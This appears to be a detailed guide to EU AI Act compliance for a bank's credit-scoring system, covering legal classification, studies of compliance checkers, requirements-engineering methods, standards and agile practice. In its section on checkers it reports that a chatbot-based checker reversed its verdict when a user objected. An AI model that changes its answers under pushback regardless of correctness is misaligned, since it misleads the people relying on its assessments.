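| Consumer Credit Directive (2023) | Does the credit assessment process personal data automatically? | Applicants can ask for an explanation and human review |
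| EU capital rules | Does the model also help calculate the bank's required capital? | The banking supervisor has to approve the model |

The bank can't copy an answer from one row to another, because the loan officer's role matters under the GDPR but doesn't affect classification under the AI Act. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. So if the bank's officers almost always follow the score, the GDPR's limits on automated decisions could apply even though the officers sign off.

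The capital rules and the AI Act give banks conflicting incentives. Banks that use their own models to calculate required capital must also use those models' ratings in their lending decisions, which favours a single system for both. But a separate capital model isn't high-risk under the AI Act, which gives banks a reason to keep two. The European Commission accepts that the two systems may feed into each other, but whether a bank really has two is decided case by case. This may depend on the systems' components, aims and connections, so the team should document those.

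The bank could keep a single record for all the laws by adding a row for each one to its use-case card, stating whether the law applies, the facts behind that answer and the person responsible. This can also save work by showing where one feature could serve two laws. For example, a screen on which an officer sets the score aside and records the reason could serve both the AI Act's duty of human oversight and the applicant's right to human review.

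### Decision trees and online compliance checkers

A decision tree orders the classification questions so that each answer leads to another question or to a result. Many free online compliance checkers are decision trees with a web interface. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of these checkers. They started with 45 tools and kept those that were public, fairly popular, based on the final Act and able to assess a system.

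| Type | Tools |
|---|---|
| Branching questionnaire | Two tools called EU AI Act Compliance Checker, one from the European Commission and one from a non-profit; TRAIL ML; TÜV Risk Navigator; Statworx AI Act Quick Check; AI Act Conformity Check |
| Fixed questionnaire | ARQNXS; EU AI Act Self-assessment Questionnaire |
| Conversational assistant | EU AI Act Insight GPT; Whisperly |
| Analysis of test results or documents | COMPL-AI; AI Compliance Verifier |

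The researchers wrote six test cases: emotion recognition at work (banned), CV screening (high-risk), a shop's chatbot (transparency duties), a supplier of a general-purpose model, an email spam filter (minimal risk) and a model used only for research (out of scope). They ran each case once through each of the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. Credit scoring was not among the cases.

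Tao and colleagues did not report how often the checkers were right or how often they disagreed. They chose not to set a correct legal answer for every output, because the answer can depend on detailed facts. They did find specific errors. In the TÜV tool, selecting "real-time biometric identification" led straight to a verdict of "prohibited", although the ban concerns police use in public places. Users had to give a legally inaccurate answer to continue. TRAIL ML avoided this error by mentioning the police and public places in its question.

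The conversational tools gave inconsistent classifications. EU AI Act Insight, a custom version of ChatGPT, wrongly classified a system as prohibited when using GPT-4o but correctly classified it as high-risk when using GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its verdict from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The first verdict was wrong, but the checker might also change a correct verdict if a user objected.

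None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that identified the user's role, so a deployer could easily mistake a provider's duties for its own. The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedge such as "may", though some hedging is proper when facts are missing. Of the 220 sentences containing words like "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction.

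Ten tools covered the bans and high-risk status, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, partly because many of the tools aim only to classify systems. The researchers rated the TÜV tool and both EU AI Act Compliance Checkers the strongest overall, so even a good tool can contain a serious error. They inspected the tools in September 2025, and some have probably changed since.

### Using a checker, a lawyer or both

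A checker costs little, takes minutes and leads a team through the questions in a sensible order, so it is useful to a bank that wants to know which of its dozens of models need attention. It should also handle the loan score, because Annex III explicitly lists credit scoring.

Checkers are least reliable where a case depends on wording or on facts the form doesn't cover, such as the mixed fraud score or the supplier's brochure. A lawyer is worth paying for in those cases and whenever the bank wants to rely on the Article 6(3) exception. Wrongly classifying a system as high-risk creates unnecessary work, but wrongly treating it as exempt can leave the bank with an unlawful system and without the records needed to fix it. Lawyers may not know that the payslip reader feeds the scoring model unless an engineer tells them.

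Compliance checkers and lawyers work best together. The team can fill in the use-case card, run two questionnaires, and give the lawyer the card, the answers and any points where the results differ. Tao and colleagues likewise recommend checkers for initial orientation and warn against treating the checkers' reports as evidence of compliance. They did not compare the tools with lawyers, so we don't know how much accuracy a lawyer adds. They also warn about confidentiality, which is a good reason not to paste internal documents into an outside chatbot.

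### How mistakes surface

The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so there are no enforcement cases to learn from yet, but some failures are easy to foresee from the rules.

A model's purpose can widen after launch even if its code doesn't change. Suppose the bank has a model that sorts customers into groups for marketing, which is outside point 5(b) as long as it plays no part in credit assessment. A year later, the credit team notices that the groups predict missed payments and adds them to the loan score. The marketing model hasn't changed, so no release check runs. The bank may discover the mistake only when a rejected applicant asks for an explanation and it finds an undocumented input. Requiring approval for every new use of a model's output would catch the mistake earlier.

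A contract can assign the wrong roles. The office assistant's supplier may have written that the bank is "the deployer", but the bank can't rely on that label if it changed the assistant's purpose. The European Commission notes that contracts can allocate duties differently when a company puts its name on someone else's high-risk system, but it doesn't say this about a company that changes a system's purpose. The companies would probably discover the error when an authority asks for the technical documentation and each says the other was supposed to write it.

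Separate teams can each interpret their own law correctly and still misjudge which rules apply to the system as a whole. The privacy team may write that an officer makes every lending decision, to show that the GDPR limits don't apply. If the AI team copies that sentence into its classification file as evidence that the system isn't high-risk, its conclusion is wrong even if an officer does make every decision. Or the risk department may merge the capital model with the loan score to satisfy the banking supervisor, without telling the colleagues who recorded the capital model as outside the AI Act.

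## Turning legal text into requirements

Once the bank knows that its scoring system is high-risk, it has to turn each duty into requirements that developers can build and testers can check. A usable requirement has an acceptance criterion, a condition that decides whether the finished work passes, but the law rarely supplies one. For example, Article 10(2)(f) of the AI Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights or cause "discrimination prohibited under Union law". This matters most where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The article doesn't specify a test that a data scientist could run.

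To derive a test from the provision, the team splits the text into single duties, follows its references to other rules, looks for ambiguities, chooses an interpretation, writes the requirement and links it to its source.

### Splitting the text into single duties

One sentence of law often contains several duties. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, separated them with fixed rules. They took the smallest labelled units of Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, such as lettered points, and split any unit that contained more than one "shall", "must" or "may". A lettered point takes its subject and verb from the sentence that introduces it. For example, Article 10(2)(f) is only a noun phrase, so it needs the opening words of Article 10(2) to become a duty.

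This produced 111 candidate requirements. The researchers dropped Article 8, permissions, statements about the powers of public bodies, and sentences that only introduce a list, which left 87. Another team that applied the same rules to the same text should get the same list. The analysis predates the July 2026 amendment.

Four people with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then classified the 87 requirements. They found that 27 directly address a risk specific to AI, 40 prescribe a process and 20 prescribe a document. So most of the bank's list will concern how people work and what they write down, much of which ordinary software tests can't check. Schnitzer and colleagues also derived 40 AI-specific sources of risk from the text, and they link Article 10(2)(f) to "harmful data bias". They call the list a minimum because Article 9 leaves providers to identify all other foreseeable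 risks. For example, a lender can hardly ignore distribution shift, in which new applicants come to differ from the people in the training data, but the list has no entry for it.

*Analyzing Regulatory Rules for Privacy and Security Requirements* (Breaux and Antón, 2008) describes a method that a team can use to break down a single duty. Breaux and Antón developed it on the privacy rule of HIPAA, a US health law. The analyst labels each statement as a definition, a right (something a person or company may do), an obligation (something they must or must not do) or a constraint that limits one of these. For rules about access to data, the analyst also records six properties. Article 10(2)(f) isn't about access, but the properties fit it fairly well.

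| Property | Entry for Article 10(2)(f) |
|---|---|
| Subject | The provider, here the bank |
| Modality | Obligation |
| Action | Examine |
| Object | Training, validation and testing data |
| Target (who receives something) | None |
| Purpose | Find biases likely to cause one of the three harms |

Filling in the first row takes some searching, because Article 10(2)(f) doesn't name anyone. The analyst has to get "provider" from Article 16.

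Breaux and Antón keep the rights that Schnitzer and colleagues drop, and the bank needs at least one of those rights. The Act permits providers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect bias (Article 10(5) in the original text). A list of duties would include the conditions but omit the permission, so a team working only from that list could wrongly conclude that it may never use data on ethnic origin to look for bias.

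### Following references and ranking exceptions

Under HIPAA, a patient can ask a hospital not to share medical information with relatives or friends. The hospital can refuse, but if it agrees, it may not share the information unless those giving the patient emergency treatment need it. The ban doesn't define who counts as a relative or friend, so the analyst has to follow a reference to another section and copy the conditions from there.

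Breaux and Antón recommend reading the whole text once before following any references, because the analyst may not yet have extracted the rules they point to. On a second pass, the analyst copies in the conditions from the referenced rules and notes the paragraph each one came from. The analyst records exceptions in a separate table of priorities. In the hospital's case, the table shows that the right to share information in an emergency takes priority over the ban.

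Extracting requirements this way is slow but not prohibitive. Two people working together spent about 26 hours extracting rules from the 55 pages of the privacy rule and another 29 hours on priorities between them. They found 300 rules and 1,894 constraints. The 58 exceptions produced more than 12,205 priorities between rules, too many for anyone to remember. Their first passes missed about a tenth of the rules, even though they had invented the method, so a bank should plan for a second pass.

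The most important reference in Article 10(2)(f), to "discrimination prohibited under Union law", doesn't cite a specific law and could mean several. The closest one for consumer loans is Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have to put into national law. It covers nationality, place of residence and the grounds listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. However, lenders may offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. The bank can therefore use Article 6 to identify which groups to examine, without treating every difference between them as unlawful.

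The next point, Article 10(2)(g), requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases found in the examination, so its findings must be specific enough to act on.

### Finding the ambiguities

People find many ambiguities in legal texts when they look for them. In *Identifying and Classifying Ambiguity for Regulatory Requirements* (2014), Massey, Rutledge and colleagues gave 17 technologists and policy analysts in a graduate course a guide to six types of ambiguity. The participants found an average of about 33 ambiguities each in 104 lines of law in 50 minutes.

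The more worrying finding, which Massey (2014) reported in a talk, is that participants considered paragraphs implementable even when they contained unintentional ambiguity. Two teams could then build different things, each following its own reading of the law, without noticing the difference. Massey and colleagues cite earlier research in which even graduate software engineering students couldn't reliably tell whether requirements met their legal obligations. In *A Strategy for Addressing Ambiguity in Regulatory Requirements*, Massey, Rutledge and colleagues add that policy analysts and software engineers approach ambiguity differently, which is a good reason to involve both.

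Engineers can learn to label legal text consistently. The four raters in the study by Schnitzer and colleagues sorted requirements into the three classes with a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was lowest on whether a requirement addresses an AI-specific risk, at 0.61, and one pair of raters reached only 0.46. The four had practised on 21 of the requirements beforehand and all worked at the same institution. None was a lawyer, so they could have agreed on a misreading.

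How a team interprets a small word can change how much software it has to write. One HIPAA paragraph lists eight types of information that a company may disclose, joined by "and". If "and" means all eight together, the software needs one case. If it means any selection of the eight, the software has to let users choose among 255 possible combinations, by Breaux and Antón's count.

Article 10(2)(f) has at least four ambiguities that would change what the bank builds.

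| Phrase | Type | Question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| "biases" | Word with several meanings | Any systematic difference between groups, or only an unfair one? |
| "likely" | Vagueness | How probable does the harm have to be? |
| "examination" | Incompleteness | Who examines the data, how, and how often? |
| "data outputs" | Unclear reference | Only the model's scores, or also the loan decisions? |

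### Choosing an interpretation and writing the requirement

The last question matters most for a lender. The bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. If its officers refused most young applicants in the past, its records contain few young borrowers, and a model trained on those records may refuse young people too. The next set of records will then have the same gap. It is safer to read "data outputs" as including past loan decisions, so the team has to examine refusals as well as repayments.

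The bank can also treat any systematic difference as a possible bias and judge afterwards whether it is justified, because it has to measure a difference before it can justify it. The people who choose its fairness metrics still need to set a numerical limit above which a difference requires an explanation.

Lawyers and data scientists shouldn't make these choices alone. In *MARLA*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-service chatbot at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg for bias. They started with seven sensitive categories, such as country of origin, and expanded the list to eleven after working with the bank's customer service team. They concluded that the legal text and technical literature would not have been enough to identify the relevant categories. A chatbot differs from a scoring system, but loan officers probably also know of groups that a lawyer would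 miss, such as recent immigrants with no local credit history.

The bank can record its choices together with the requirement.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | DATA-07 |
| Source | AI Act, Article 10(2)(f); Consumer Credit Directive, Article 6; Charter, Article 21 |
| Requirement | Before training on new loan records, the data team examines them for differences between protected groups in numbers, repayment and past refusals |
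| Acceptance criterion | A dated report covers every group on the approved list, and a named reviewer has explained each difference above the agreed limit or ordered a correction |
| Interpretation | "Data outputs" includes past loan decisions, because the bank has no repayment data on people it refused |
| Decided by | Lawyer, lead data scientist and credit manager, January 2027 |
| Review when | A court ruling, new standard, new loan product or newly identified group affects the interpretation |

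Article 10(2)(f) requires an examination for bias, so the criterion doesn't require equal results for every group. A rule that limits the difference in approval rates to 20% would be easier to automate, but the data could pass it without anyone having looked at the refusals. If the bank has no data on a group, the report should explain how the team looked for bias anyway or why it couldn't.

The source field makes the requirement traceable. Breaux and Antón distinguish a compliant system, which does nothing the law forbids, from an accountable one, in which someone can trace every action to the software responsible and the rule that governs it. The bank should also link DATA-07 to the script that compares the groups and to each report. If the directive changes, the team can then find everything that depends on it.

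### Goal-based descriptive models

A table suits a single requirement but doesn't show how several requirements together fulfil a duty. A goal-based descriptive model shows this by breaking a goal into smaller goals and then into tasks for particular people. Nòmos is a goal-based notation that also includes the law. *Theory of Regulatory Compliance for Requirements Engineering* (Jureta, Siena and colleagues, 2018) uses it to diagram a hospital's duty not to disclose a patient's health information. An arrow between the duty and the hospital's goal of booking services internally means that the hospital complies with the duty by achieving the goal.

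In a model for the bank, the duty to examine data for harmful bias would connect to the goal "find harmful bias in loan records before training". To meet that goal, the bank must compare groups among past borrowers and estimate what the records lack because it refused some applicants. Each of these smaller goals leads to a task that needs an owner. If nobody owns the second task, the diagram shows that the bank hasn't fulfilled the duty, even if it completes the first perfectly.

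Jureta and colleagues combine the diagrams with a theory of compliance. Their formula has three inputs: a specification of what the people and software will do, a model of the law as the team interprets it, and assumptions that connect the two. The system complies if the specification and assumptions together support every legal rule in the model and the supporting arguments withstand all objections. An argument for a claim is a consistent set of statements that implies the claim and includes no unnecessary statements. An objection can contradict either the claim or a statement in the argument for it.

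Suppose the bank claims that it examines its data for prohibited discrimination because it compares applicants by sex and age. This assumes that sex and age cover the relevant groups. If a lawyer objects that the directive also covers nationality, the claim fails, although nothing in the software has changed. Adding nationality to the comparison defeats the objection and restores the claim, but the claim fails again if someone points out that disability is missing. This kind of reasoning is closer to how lawyers argue than ordinary logic, in which a new fact can never overturn a valid conclusion.

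These models take time to draw, and lawyers may not recognise the law in them. Kosenkov, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues point out in *Vision for an Artefact-based Approach to Regulatory Requirements Engineering* (2021) that laws often state their own goals in their preambles, and that it is unclear how these relate to the goals in engineers' models. They also criticise the field's reliance on a theory of rights that the legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld published in 1913 for judicial reasoning. Nòmos uses this theory, which pairs every duty with another person's claim. It isn't obvious who holds that claim under Article 10(2)(f). Loan applicants have no clear right to see the examination, but a market surveillance authority can demand the records.

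A related notation, Legal-GRL, applies a general language for diagramming goals to legal texts. *Modeling Regulatory Ambiguities for Requirements Analysis*, by Massey, Holtgrefe and Ghanavati, proposes extending it so that engineers can model the law's ambiguities separately from the software and trace each interpretive decision to the requirements it affects. If a court rejected the bank's reading of "data outputs", the team could see at once which parts of the design depend on it. The proposal has not been tested, and the interpretation field in DATA-07 provides a simpler version of it. A bank with a few dozen requirements can probably manage with the table, but a diagram becomes more useful when one duty depends on the work of several departments.

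### GuideMe and its catalogue of controls

GuideMe, a six-step method for the GDPR, spares developers much of the legal analysis by offering ready-made solutions. Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale illustrate it in *The Grace Period Has Ended* with a university library that has begun using students' fingerprints to let them in and lend them books.

1. In the data audit, staff list what personal data the university holds, where they come from and who uses them.
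2. In the gap analysis, engineers and privacy experts compare this with the law. They find that the library doesn't need fingerprints to lend books, which breaches the principle of data minimisation.
3. In planning, they look up data minimisation in a catalogue of 40 privacy controls. They choose a cryptographic credential that proves a student's entitlement without revealing more than necessary. An engineer then fills in a template that names the legal provision, the situation, the control and its benefit.
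4. In the plan review, everyone involved considers costs and side effects and can choose a different control.
5. In execution, developers build the control.
6. In the evaluation, legal and technical experts check that the system meets the requirement, and they schedule regular audits.

The catalogue gives an engineer without legal training a short list of solutions that have worked elsewhere. Its developers asked five researchers which controls suit which GDPR principles and kept the matches that a majority supported. Two experienced IT analysts then reviewed the requirements for two university examples. They found the requirements clearer than the GDPR and could trace each one to its article. They wouldn't confirm that a project could realistically meet the requirements, because they knew nothing about budgets or conflicting demands. Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale had not yet followed the method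 through a full development project.

The first two steps would work well for the bank. An audit would show that it holds no repayment data on refused applicants, and the gap analysis would identify this as a problem under Article 10(2)(f). The third step wouldn't work, because a catalogue of privacy controls has no remedy for missing repayment data. Schnitzer and colleagues' 40 sources of risk could be the start of a catalogue for AI, but they cover only problems, so the bank would have to find the solutions itself.

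### Separate models of the law and the software

Kosenkov and colleagues want lawyers and engineers to work independently before they compare results. They call this approach artefact-based because it treats both laws and software specifications as artefacts, or things made for a purpose. Lawyers mark up a law with categories such as "subject of law" and "object of law", while engineers describe the software in terms such as users, functions and types of data. A shared vocabulary then connects the two sets of terms, so that a "subject of law" and a "user" are both actors.

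In the researchers' GDPR example, the legal term "controller" may correspond to "Admin" and "Editor" in the software. It is less clear whether "personal data" in the law means the same as "user data" in the software. To find out, the team looks up how the GDPR defines personal data and checks whether the specification describes user data in enough detail to compare the two. If it doesn't, the specification has a gap.

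The same comparison would help the bank with the phrase "training, validation and testing data sets". The engineers would have to name every source that matches it, including any score that the bank buys from a credit agency and feeds into its model. A team could easily forget that score because another company calculates it. But the bank would have to pay for two models and a vocabulary to connect them. Kosenkov and colleagues hadn't yet built the vocabulary or tested the approach when they published it.

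Engineers may be more comfortable with a product quality model, which divides quality into properties such as reliability and security. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024), by Jessica Kelly and colleagues, adds properties that the AI Act requires but existing models lack. The researchers map the Act's requirements to these properties and refine them into characteristics a team can measure. They then use contracts to divide the work among companies, with a car industry supply chain as their example. In engineering, a contract is a guarantee that holds as long as certain assumptions do. In the bank's case, a credit agency could guarantee that it will report how often its data are missing for each age group, on the assumption that the bank supplies correct dates of birth.

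This approach brings the bank closest to something it can measure, but it fits Article 10(2)(f) only in part. A quality model describes the product, so it could include a property such as "balance between groups in the training data". But the provision also requires someone to examine the data, and a data set can be balanced even if nobody has examined it. The approach should work better for accuracy and robustness under Article 15, which are properties of the system itself.

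### How companies do this work

Companies seem to use few of these methods. For *Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities When Inferring Requirements From Regulations* (2024), Elahidoost, Mendez and colleagues studied four projects at itestra, which builds custom business software. Two were in banking, one in insurance and one in public services, and all had been running since 2016 or earlier. The researchers interviewed the most senior person on each project and read project documents.

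The teams worked with Word files, spreadsheets, wiki pages and tickets. The researchers had expected to find software that analyses legal language and found none. On three projects, itestra's own analysts helped to interpret the rules. On the other project, the client's experts did this and handed over finished requirements. As one interviewee put it, "you never get the regulation itself". Receiving finished requirements saves developers time, but they can't notice when the client has misread the law.

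Interviewees struggled with interpretation and with rules that arrived late and changed often. The final version of one tax document regularly came so late that the team had to guess its contents in advance. The bank is in a similar position with the AI Act standards still in development. Another interviewee said that "you must be able to explain ten years later why" a calculation is where it is, which is the best practical argument for writing down the interpretation behind DATA-07. The study covers only one company and four interviews, and some of its rules, such as lists of countries for tax reporting, are far more specific than the AI Act.

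Preparation for the AI Act looks similar. Of the 15 people Lai and colleagues surveyed, 14 rated the Act as important for their organisation or projects, but only one organisation had fully implemented and monitored internal requirements. Checklists, tables and wikis were among the most common ways to handle compliance, and nobody collected evidence automatically. Almost half spent less than ten hours a month working out which legal duties affected their projects and checking that they met them. At that rate, the 55 hours that Breaux and Antón spent on HIPAA would take more than five months. The respondents' organisations were already interested in the subject, so other companies are probably less prepared.

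### Language models as assistants

Researchers tried to automate this work long before language models could do it. *Extracting Rights and Obligations from Regulations* describes a tool that marks up rights and obligations for Breaux and Antón's method. Someone must first write grammatical rules for the tool by hand, a step that language models don't require.

The clearest accuracy figures are for trace links, which connect requirements to legal provisions. *Classifier or Prompt* (2025) compared a classifier trained for this task with a general language model given careful instructions. The classifier found 67% of the correct links in a benchmark, but only 15% in unfamiliar documents linked to the GDPR. The general model found 84% in the same documents, but only about 30% of the links it proposed were correct, so an engineer would have to reject about seven in ten. That can still save time,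 because rejecting a wrong link is quicker than finding a missing one in a long law. The 16% it missed are more dangerous than the wrong links, because nothing prompts an engineer to look for them. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what a team could achieve today.

In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 80% of practitioners would let an AI agent draft and structure requirements, while 40% would let it match AI Act duties to their requirements and other project documents. Most wanted error rates of 10% or less. Just over half preferred an assistant whose work always needs human approval, and 60% said faithful source citations were essential for trust. This is sensible because a reviewer can check a quoted provision in seconds.

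For Article 10(2)(f), a current model could split the text, suggest the Consumer Credit Directive and draft most of DATA-07. It could also generate arguments for either reading of "data outputs". Accuracy figures don't help the bank choose between those readings, because they measure how often a model's answers match settled ones. No court has settled this question, so the bank has to choose a reading it is willing to defend.

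### Whether law can be hard-coded

Some legal scholars doubt that engineers should turn law into software rules. Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes argue that privacy law can't be hard-coded, because people have to apply its open terms to each situation. Ayala-Rivera and Pasquale summarise them as concluding that privacy by design also needs a communication strategy. Mireille Hildebrandt, a lawyer and philosopher, worries that code fixes one interpretation in advance and applies it to everyone, whereas people can dispute the meaning of a written law in court. On this view, the vagueness of "likely" in Article 10(2)(f) is deliberate, and an engineer who replaces it with a number changes the law.

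The usual reply is that recording an interpretation doesn't hard-code it as long as people can revise it. Jureta and colleagues call a claim of compliance "at best a tentative assertion, open to revision" when the law, the software or the arguments change. Buscemi and colleagues likewise expect much of the assessment under the AI Act to depend on expert judgement, because many properties have no agreed threshold.

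The critics are right about the simplest way to implement Article 10(2)(f). Suppose the bank's software accepts any data set in which approval rates are close enough between men and women and between young and old people. It would accept records that are badly skewed against recent immigrants, and it would keep accepting them after a court ruled that such records breach the Act, until someone remembered to update the rule.

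DATA-07 does better, because the software only produces the comparisons and a person judges them. It also has a date, a reason and a list of events that should trigger a review. But the script is still hard-coded to compare only the groups on the approved list, so a reviewer never sees a difference that affects a group nobody thought of. Any automated check has this limitation, and the bank can reduce it by letting loan officers and complaints staff add groups to the list.

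Hildebrandt's objection is harder to answer. Rejected applicants can't dispute the bank's reading of "data outputs" if they don't know about it. Jureta and colleagues themselves predict that a team will check compliance against only a few shallow arguments when nobody is there to object. The three people who signed DATA-07 have little reason to challenge their own decision. The bank could ask for objections from a lawyer who took no part in it, or from a consumer organisation that sees the cases of people banks have refused.

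## Building legal duties into the team's process

A requirement has no effect until someone schedules the work. DATA-07, for example, requires the bank's data team to check new loan records for bias before training. The team will probably do this even in a busy week if it is a normal step in every retraining, but may forget it if it is recorded only in a lawyer's spreadsheet. Companies use process practices at two levels to prevent this. The organisation sets policies, responsibilities and approvals for all its AI systems, and each team adds the resulting tasks to its own routine.

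### Article 17 and EN 18286

Article 17(1) of the AI Act lists 13 elements that a provider's quality management system must have. They include a strategy for complying with the law, procedures for design, testing and data management, and a framework that sets out who is accountable for what.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the October 2025 draft of the harmonised standard EN 18286, turns Article 17 into tasks, although the published wording may differ. A provider identifies the legal requirements for each AI system and rewrites them as system requirements that are complete, unambiguous, verifiable and free of conflicts. Its test plans must include numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results. So the bank has to fill in the "agreed limit" in DATA-07, and the draft doesn't give a figure for it.

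The draft also requires a specific role to be accountable for overseeing risk management and approving risk controls. The provider remains responsible for any work it outsources and must be able to link every version of a system to its documentation and evidence. If an auditor asks about a loan the bank refused in June, the bank should be able to find out which model produced the score and how that model performed in tests.

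The standard helps the bank less than it helps most providers, because banking rules already cover most of Article 17. An annex to the draft lists the parts of the Act for which the standard gives a presumption of conformity. The annex includes two of the bank's three remaining elements, monitoring after release and incident reporting, without conditions. It includes the third, risk management, only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9. A separate draft standard, prEN 18228, covers risk management systems.

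### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how any organisation manages the AI systems it builds or uses. The organisation writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, and audits itself. It also compares its measures with a reference list of 38 controls and justifies any it leaves out. An independent certifier can then check the management system and issue a certificate.

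The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in the same year. The framework is guidance, and NIST doesn't certify organisations against it. It groups the work into four functions. Under "govern", the bank would set policies and responsibilities. Under "map", it would describe the scoring system, its setting and the people it could harm. Under "measure", it would test for those harms, and under "manage", it would decide which to deal with first and how. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate.

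| | Article 17 | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Voluntary standard with a presumption of conformity | Voluntary standard | Voluntary guidance |
| Who it is for | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of AI systems | Any organisation that makes or uses AI | Any organisation that makes or uses AI |
| Aim | Systems that comply with the AI Act | Systems that comply with the AI Act | Responsible management of AI under the organisation's own policy | Lower risks to people, organisations and society |
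| Main content | 13 elements of a quality management system | Procedures and records for those elements | Policy, risk and impact assessments, controls, audits | Govern, map, measure, manage |

A bank with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, but the certifier hasn't tested whether the bank's credit-scoring system meets the AI Act. Suppose the bank's procedure requires a bias review before each release. The data team finds that the model underrates young applicants, and a manager signs a form accepting the risk. Everyone followed the procedure, so the bank could keep its certificate while selling loans with a system that breaches the Act.

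The two standards also differ in what they cover. CEN-CENELEC define quality as meeting regulatory requirements, while an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own objectives. A comparison table in the draft lists no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 for the regulatory compliance strategy or the chapter on operation, which covers suppliers, system changes, monitoring after release and incident reporting. The table slightly overstates the gap, because the part of that chapter on correcting failures comes from ISO/IEC 42001.

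According to the draft's annex, the presumption of conformity from following EN 18286 covers most of Article 17, the monitoring duty in Article 72 and one sentence of Article 11. The bank still has to show separately that the scoring system meets Articles 9 to 15.

### Sprints, backlogs and the Definition of Done

Little of this is specific enough to guide a developer's daily work. Many software teams use agile methods, which divide work into short cycles so they can change plans as they learn. In Scrum, the best-known of these methods, each cycle is a sprint of up to a month. A product owner keeps the backlog, an ordered list of work still to do. In backlog refinement, the team clarifies upcoming items and splits the large ones. At the end of a sprint, the team shows its results in a sprint review and discusses its way of working in a retrospective. A Scrum master helps everyone follow the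 method.

The Definition of Done is a list of conditions that work must meet before the team can call it finished, such as "a colleague has reviewed the code". Many teams also keep a working agreement, a short set of rules for how they work together.

Where a duty belongs depends on how often it recurs. Building a log of every score is one-off work, so it becomes a backlog item. The technical documentation has to be kept current with every change, so that duty goes into the Definition of Done. DATA-07 applies only to new loan records, so the team can make it a condition for items that involve new data.

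Keeping legal duties in a separate compliance list works less well than building them into the team's process. *Compliance Requirements in Large-Scale Software Development* (Usman, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) studied a large telecommunications product at Ericsson, where teams handled business requirements as use cases and compliance requirements separately. Developers found it hard to concentrate on both, and the business requirements took up most of their capacity.

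### Twelve items for agile teams

*Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development*, which Dennis Schrader and colleagues published in August 2026, is the most direct attempt to build the AI Act into these routines. They rated the relevance of each of the Act's 113 articles to a development team as high, medium or low on three dimensions: technical (data, monitoring and tools), normative (the duties of providers and deployers) and organisational (roles and processes). They then matched the articles rated high on at least one dimension with known problems of agile teams that work with AI, such as unclear ownership. They grouped the results into five clusters and derived 12 items.

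The articles rated highly relevant were mostly Articles 9 to 15 and Article 50. The technical dimension received the fewest high ratings, which fits Schnitzer and colleagues' finding that most of the requirements prescribe a process or a document.

One rating rule seems wrong for compliance work. When the researchers remained unsure about an article, they rated it medium, and a medium rating produces no items. The rule can therefore leave unclear duties off the list, though a team should give them more attention than clear ones.

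Eleven practitioners rated each item from 1 to 5 on three scales. The table gives the median ratings.

| Cluster | Item | Understandable | Relevant | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles | Assign responsibility for AI use, in line with provider and deployer roles | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Roles | Record the roles in a working agreement or Definition of Done | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk and quality | Check and document data quality continuously | 4 | 4 | 4 |
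| Risk and quality | Identify, assess and document AI risks repeatedly | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Risk and quality | Review AI outputs regularly under human oversight | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Transparency | Document work so that others can trace the influence of AI | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Transparency | Discuss AI influence in regular meetings such as sprint reviews | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Monitoring | Reflect on regulatory changes in retrospectives | 4 | 3 | 3 |
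| Monitoring | Set up a procedure to check and document compliance continuously | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Sandboxes | Deploy AI systems in a sandbox before real use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sandboxes | Discuss sandbox results in reviews or retrospectives | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Sandboxes | Document sandbox use | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Reviewing AI outputs probably did best because teams already do something like it. One interviewee pointed out that existing code reviews cover AI-generated code. A sales manager at an IT services company gave the survey's only "strongly disagree", on the feasibility of documenting AI's influence. Participants accepted the principle of documenting it, but teams with no established way to do this expected too much work. Schrader and colleagues suggest short markers on backlog items, proposed code changes and review notes, because participants considered heavy templates the least feasible option.

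One interviewee objected to discussing regulatory changes in retrospectives, arguing that such topics "require organizational coordination rather than team-internal self-regulation". That seems right. The draft of EN 18286 requires top management to make someone responsible for reviewing the legal requirements, so a development team shouldn't have to discover a new rule for itself.

Two interviewees noticed a bigger problem, that developing AI differs from developing with AI. Several items suit developing with AI better. If the bank's programmers use a coding assistant, marking the code it wrote may be good practice, but Articles 11 and 13 concern the scoring system's documentation and the instructions for its users. Even the best-rated item has this weakness. A team could review AI outputs every week without giving loan officers a way to set a score aside, but Article 14 requires the provider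 to design the system so that the officers can oversee it.

The sandbox items contain a similar confusion. Developers often call an isolated test environment a sandbox, but Article 57 concerns regulatory sandboxes, which an authority supervises. The bank could complete all three items on its own test server without contacting an authority.

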